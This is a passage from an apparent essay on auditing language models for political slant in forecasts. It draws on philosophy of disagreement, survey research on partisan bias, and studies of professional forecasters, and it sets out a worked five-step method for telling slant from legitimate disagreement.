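The same gap exists for Gaza, where the available work has models rate news coverage instead of forecast events. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), three models rated BBC coverage of the Israel–Hamas war on a scale where negative scores mean left-leaning. DeepSeek gave it −0.31, Gemini −0.08 and BERT, an older language model, +0.35. An auditor repeating the Ukraine design for Gaza would need to sort news sources by side, and such wide disagreement between models is a good reason to have people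 from both sides do the sorting.

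## Telling slant from legitimate disagreement

Suppose Party A governs, a model puts the chance of a recession at 35%, and economists allied with Party B put it at 60%. B's supporters could say the model is slanted toward the government. An auditor has to rule out other explanations before attributing the gap to slant. The model may be right, the economists may have newer data, or both figures may be reasonable readings of unclear evidence.

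### How many answers the evidence allows

Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one degree of belief. Those who accept uniqueness think it does, so if the model and the economists have the same evidence, at least one of them is wrong. Permissivists think evidence sometimes allows a range, so 35% and 60% could both be rational.

Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) with a thought experiment. If the evidence allowed two opposite conclusions, a person could do just as well by taking a pill that induced one of them at random as by weighing the evidence. White finds this absurd. Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that people apply standards rather than choosing at random, and can reasonably expect their own standards to lead toward the truth. Two economists, for example, may differ in how far they trust historical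 patterns. One relies on a warning sign that preceded most past recessions, while the other thinks the economy has changed too much for it to work.

An auditor doesn't have to settle this debate, because a model can be slanted even if permissivism is true. Suppose the evidence allows anything from 40% to 55% on each of many equally likely events. A model that answers 55% whenever the event would help Party A and 40% whenever it would help Party B gives only reasonable answers, but it leans toward A by 7.5 points. Outcomes also narrow the range of reasonable answers. If 54% of several hundred such events happen, a forecaster who keeps answering 40% can no longer defend that answer by appealing to different standards.

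### When equals disagree

A related debate concerns epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence. In David Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident in their answers. Adam Elga similarly defends an "equal weight view", on which people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each person reasoned on this occasion. If $43 is correct, the friend who made the mistake has more reason to change their answer.

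Political opponents often deny that they are peers. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither side has much reason to think the other equally likely to be right. Forecasters can address this objection by comparing track records. If the model and the economists have similar Brier scores on past questions, they are peers in the relevant sense.

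Compromise also has a mathematical justification. Whether or not the recession happens, the midpoint of 35% and 60% has a Brier score 0.016 lower than the average of the two forecasters' scores, though the better forecaster may still get a worse score by moving to the midpoint. A model that stays at 35% after reading the economists' forecast may give it too little weight, but this is slant only if the model moves more readily toward Party A's economists than toward Party B's.

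### Why Aumann's theorem rarely applies

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two people with the same prior probabilities must reach the same estimate once their estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. This holds even if they have quite different information. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Cowen and Hanson explain that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

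Two people who combine their evidence can reasonably agree on a probability outside the range of their original estimates. Suppose both start at 50%, then see independent pieces of evidence. One person's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, giving 80%, and the other's multiplies them by 1.5, giving 60%. If each knows that the other started at 50% and saw independent evidence, they can infer the strength of that evidence from the other's estimate. Together the evidence multiplies the odds by 6, so both should move to 86%. An auditor who expected a reasonable answer to lie between 60% and 80% would mistake the 86% estimate for slant.

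The conditions of Aumann's theorem rarely hold in politics. Economists on the left and right often start with different views about tax cuts, so they don't share a prior. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman, 2015) shows that even a shared prior isn't enough. Aumann's proof also assumes it is common knowledge between the two people which prior they share and that each updates on it by the standard Bayesian rule. Partisans who suspect each other of bias don't meet that condition. Lasting disagreement between a model and a party therefore doesn't prove that either is irrational.

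### How far apart partisans really are

Aumann's theorem also requires people to know each other's real estimates, and partisans don't always reveal theirs. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked Americans factual questions about the economy in 2004 and 2008, under George W. Bush. Errors that suited the respondent's own party made up 39.6% of answers, and errors that suited the other party made up 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Paying $1 or $2 for each correct answer cut the bias to 6.1 points. In 2008, asking people to be as accurate as possible worked about as well. Mentioning President Bush in the questions roughly halved the effect of these incentives, though that difference could be due to chance.

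Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. Small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The researchers conclude that the apparent gap in factual beliefs may be more illusory than real.

Researchers still disagree about what the unpaid answers mean. Prior and colleagues argue that some partisans know the correct answer but give one that flatters their party. Sood, one of those colleagues, has since found evidence that many people are instead guessing in their party's favour. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) report in *Partisan Knowledge Gap* that party gaps are about 40% smaller when survey questions don't encourage guessing. Under either explanation, an auditor who uses ordinary survey answers as the human baseline will overstate how far partisans' beliefs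 differ, which will make a model's slant look smaller by comparison.

### When the presidency changes hands

Partisans' views of the economy can reverse within weeks. Between October and December 2024, a period that included Donald Trump's election win, the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index fell from 91.4 to 70.9 among Democrats and rose from 53.6 to 81.6 among Republicans (Axios, *Democrats are gloomy about the economy, and Republicans are optimistic*, 2024). According to Hsu (2024), people whose party held the White House were more positive than supporters of the other party by 20 points under Bush and Obama, 40 under Trump and 36 under Biden.

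The reversal isn't necessarily bias. Trump had not yet taken office in December, but people had good reason to expect new policies. The University of Michigan's *Election had minor influence on consumer sentiment trends* (2024) attributes the reversal to the two groups' contrasting views of how those policies would work.

In *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) tested how much of such a reversal people really believe. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and about 1,000 in March 2025, and roughly half of each group took both surveys. Among respondents with no reward for accuracy, Democrats' expected inflation rose from 1.7% to 11.6%, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Other respondents could earn up to $10, paid a year later, if their forecast proved accurate. The reward reduced the gap between the parties' distributions of forecasts by about 70%,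 and the difference in averages was no longer statistically significant.

The preliminary paper also gives everyone the same Federal Reserve projections, which helps separate three causes of a partisan gap:

| Cause | Does the gap survive payment for accuracy? | Do paid partisans react differently to the same new information? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk (saying things they don't believe) | No | No |
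| Different information | Yes | No |
| Motivated reasoning | Yes | Yes |

Most of the gap seemed to arise because people had no stake in answering accurately. An auditor can't pay a model for accuracy, but can ask it to be accurate and give it the same information as the people whose estimates differ from its own.

### Partisan error among professionals

Party affiliation can affect the work of even professional forecasters, who have a reputation to protect. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, identified the party affiliations of forecasters in a Wall Street Journal survey. Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted GDP growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did, and were less accurate. The two groups' forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates showed no such gap. Wake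 Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025) reports that both groups made similar growth forecasts under Democratic presidents.

The paper's explanation is that forecasters combine noisy data with political priors:

forecast = w × data + (1 − w) × prior

Suppose two economists' priors for growth differ by one point. If both give the data a weight of 65%, their forecasts differ by 0.35 points. For a variable with better data, such as unemployment, they might give the data a weight of 95%, and the same difference in priors would move their forecasts only 0.05 points apart. If models combine information in a similar way, auditors are most likely to find slant where the evidence is thin, so a model that passes a test on unemployment could still fail one on growth.

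Analysts' party affiliation also affects credit ratings. Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2018), in *Partisan Professionals*, compared analysts who covered the same firm in the same quarter and found that those outside the president's party downgraded firms more often. Differences between the firms can't explain this result, but the comparison alone can't show which analysts were right.

Other studies find little connection between ideology and accuracy. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes Tetlock's test of some 280 experts, who made about 28,000 predictions. Better and worse forecasters differed in their style of thinking but not in their politics. In *Predicting progress*, a three-year tournament with 520 participants, ideology again had limited power to predict accuracy. But two groups with the same Brier score can be slanted in opposite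 directions.

### Do models reason like partisans?

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four experiments on political motivated reasoning with ten models, mostly small or older ones. In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law. Some expected to justify their party affiliation later, which pushed their opinions toward their party's position. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to encourage accuracy. The models received the same texts and questions, without instructions to play a particular person.

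The models didn't respond to these cues as people had. The researchers compared average opinions across conditions using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.53 on the energy law but −0.26 in an experiment on oil drilling and immigration, and no model had a strong positive correlation in any experiment. The models' opinions also followed their ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. In the experiment on tax cuts and a student bill, the correlation between opinions and ratings was 0.90 for people and between 0.19 and 0.66 for models.

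These results don't show that the models are free of slant. The experiments measured opinions and ratings of arguments, not probabilities. A model that always leaned ten points left and ignored every cue would also have correlated poorly with people. The results do suggest that a remedy that reduces partisan bias in people, such as an appeal for accuracy, may not work on a model.

Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four experiments, and several models' response rates depended on the cue, which is another reason to count refusals.

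### Five checks on a 25-point gap

An auditor can examine the recession forecasts by asking five questions in order, starting with the cheapest to answer.

The two sides may be answering different questions. "Recession" can mean two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, or a downturn declared by an official committee. In the United States, that committee belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research and also considers jobs, income and spending. US GDP fell in both of the first two quarters of 2022, according to the figures first published, but the committee declared no recession. The time limit can matter even more. If the model's 35% covers 12 months and the economists' 60% covers 24, then, assuming constant risk, the model's figure is equivalent to 1 − 0.65² ≈ 58% over 24 months, almost the same as the economists' figure.

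Even if the definitions and time limits match, the economists may have treated the question as a chance to criticise the government. The auditor asks them again in private and pays them for accuracy. Their median falls to 55%, leaving a gap of 20 points.

*Do they have the same information?* The economists have seen a weak jobs report that came out after the model was trained. When the auditor gives the model that report and the economists' other data, its estimate rises to 45%, so missing information accounted for half of the remaining gap.

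*Is the dispute about values?* Someone who thinks that missing a recession is three times as bad as a false alarm should prepare for one whenever its probability exceeds 25%. This justifies acting early, but it doesn't justify stating a higher probability. The auditor should therefore ask for the probability and the recommended policy separately. If the model and the economists agreed on the probability but disagreed about how cautious to be, the dispute would be about values. Suppose that here the ten-point gap in probability remains.

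*Does valence predict the gap once the evidence is fixed?* The auditor now gives the model and the economists two versions of the same economic briefing, one with Party A in government and one with Party B. Three possible results have very different meanings:

| Model: A governs / B governs | Economists: A governs / B governs | What changes with the party |
|---|---|---|
| 45% / 45% | 55% / 41% | The economists' estimate |
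| 45% / 59% | 55% / 55% | The model's estimate |
| 45% / 45% | 55% / 55% | Neither |

All three cases start from the same ten-point gap under Party A. If only the economists' estimate changes when Party B takes over, the auditor has no evidence against the model. If neither estimate changes, the model and the economists judge the data differently. If the model's estimate rises from 45% to 59%, the model appears to lean toward A by seven points, half the difference. The auditor can then use the valence regression to check whether the pattern holds across many questions.

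Even a consistent pattern might be justified, since one party's policies may really make recessions more likely.

*Does the gap reduce accuracy or make the probabilities incoherent?* One outcome is weak evidence. If the recession happens, it favours the economists' 55% over the model's 45% by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. Distinguishing those two probabilities reliably takes about 200 independent questions with a similar gap.

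The auditor can detect slant before outcomes are known by checking the model's answers for coherence. In a separate conversation, the auditor can ask the model whether the governing party affects the risk of recession once the figures in the briefing are known. If it consistently answers that the party makes no difference but still gives 45% under A and 59% under B, its estimates contradict its own account of the evidence, which would justify calling it slanted. If it instead answers that B's policies raise the risk, the auditor needs outcomes or good studies of those policies to know whether the difference is slant.

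An inaccurate reference forecast may have an innocent explanation too. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) shows that a forecaster who informs policy can have good reason to give biased forecasts. In a simplified example, inflation will be two points above target unless the central bank acts. For each point of excess inflation in the forecast, the bank's response will lower inflation by either 0.5 or 1.5 points, with equal probability. A forecast of 1 point above target is right on average. But a forecast of 0.94 has a smaller average squared error (0.235 against 0.250) because it leads to a smaller and so more predictable response. Inflation then averages 1.06 points above target, so the forecasts are systematically too low. A model whose forecasts differ from such a forecaster's may be closer to the expected outcome.

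### When one side is right

On some questions, an accurate model will agree with one party's supporters. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under Ronald Reagan. Prior and colleagues cite a 1988 survey in which more than 80% of strong Republicans, but about 30% of strong Democrats, said unemployment had improved. In 1996, after the budget deficit had fallen sharply under Bill Clinton, 39% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said it had decreased. A model that got both facts right would agree with Republicans on unemployment and with Democrats on the deficit.

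These examples happen to balance, but a longer list might not. If it doesn't, a model forced to agree equally often with both parties would have to give wrong answers.

Moving a model's probabilities toward a party's has a similar risk. If a developer moves a forecast a fraction k of the way toward a reference forecast, its error becomes:

new error = (1 − k) × model's error + k × reference's error

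Suppose the evidence supports a 42% chance of recession. The model's 45% is 3 points too high, and the economists' 55% is 13 points too high. Moving the model halfway to the economists, to 50%, raises its error to 8 points and the penalty in its expected Brier score from 0.0009 to 0.0064. If the evidence instead supported 52%, the same correction would reduce the model's error from 7 points to 2. The two forecasts are 10 points apart in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the size of the gap whether a correction will help.

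Reducing bias doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. In the 2008 survey by Prior and colleagues, the appeal for accuracy reduced partisan bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, but the share of correct answers barely changed, from 33.2% to 33.5%. Respondents made fewer errors that suited their own party and more that suited the other. A developer who checked only whether a model's errors favoured both parties equally would count a similar change as a success.
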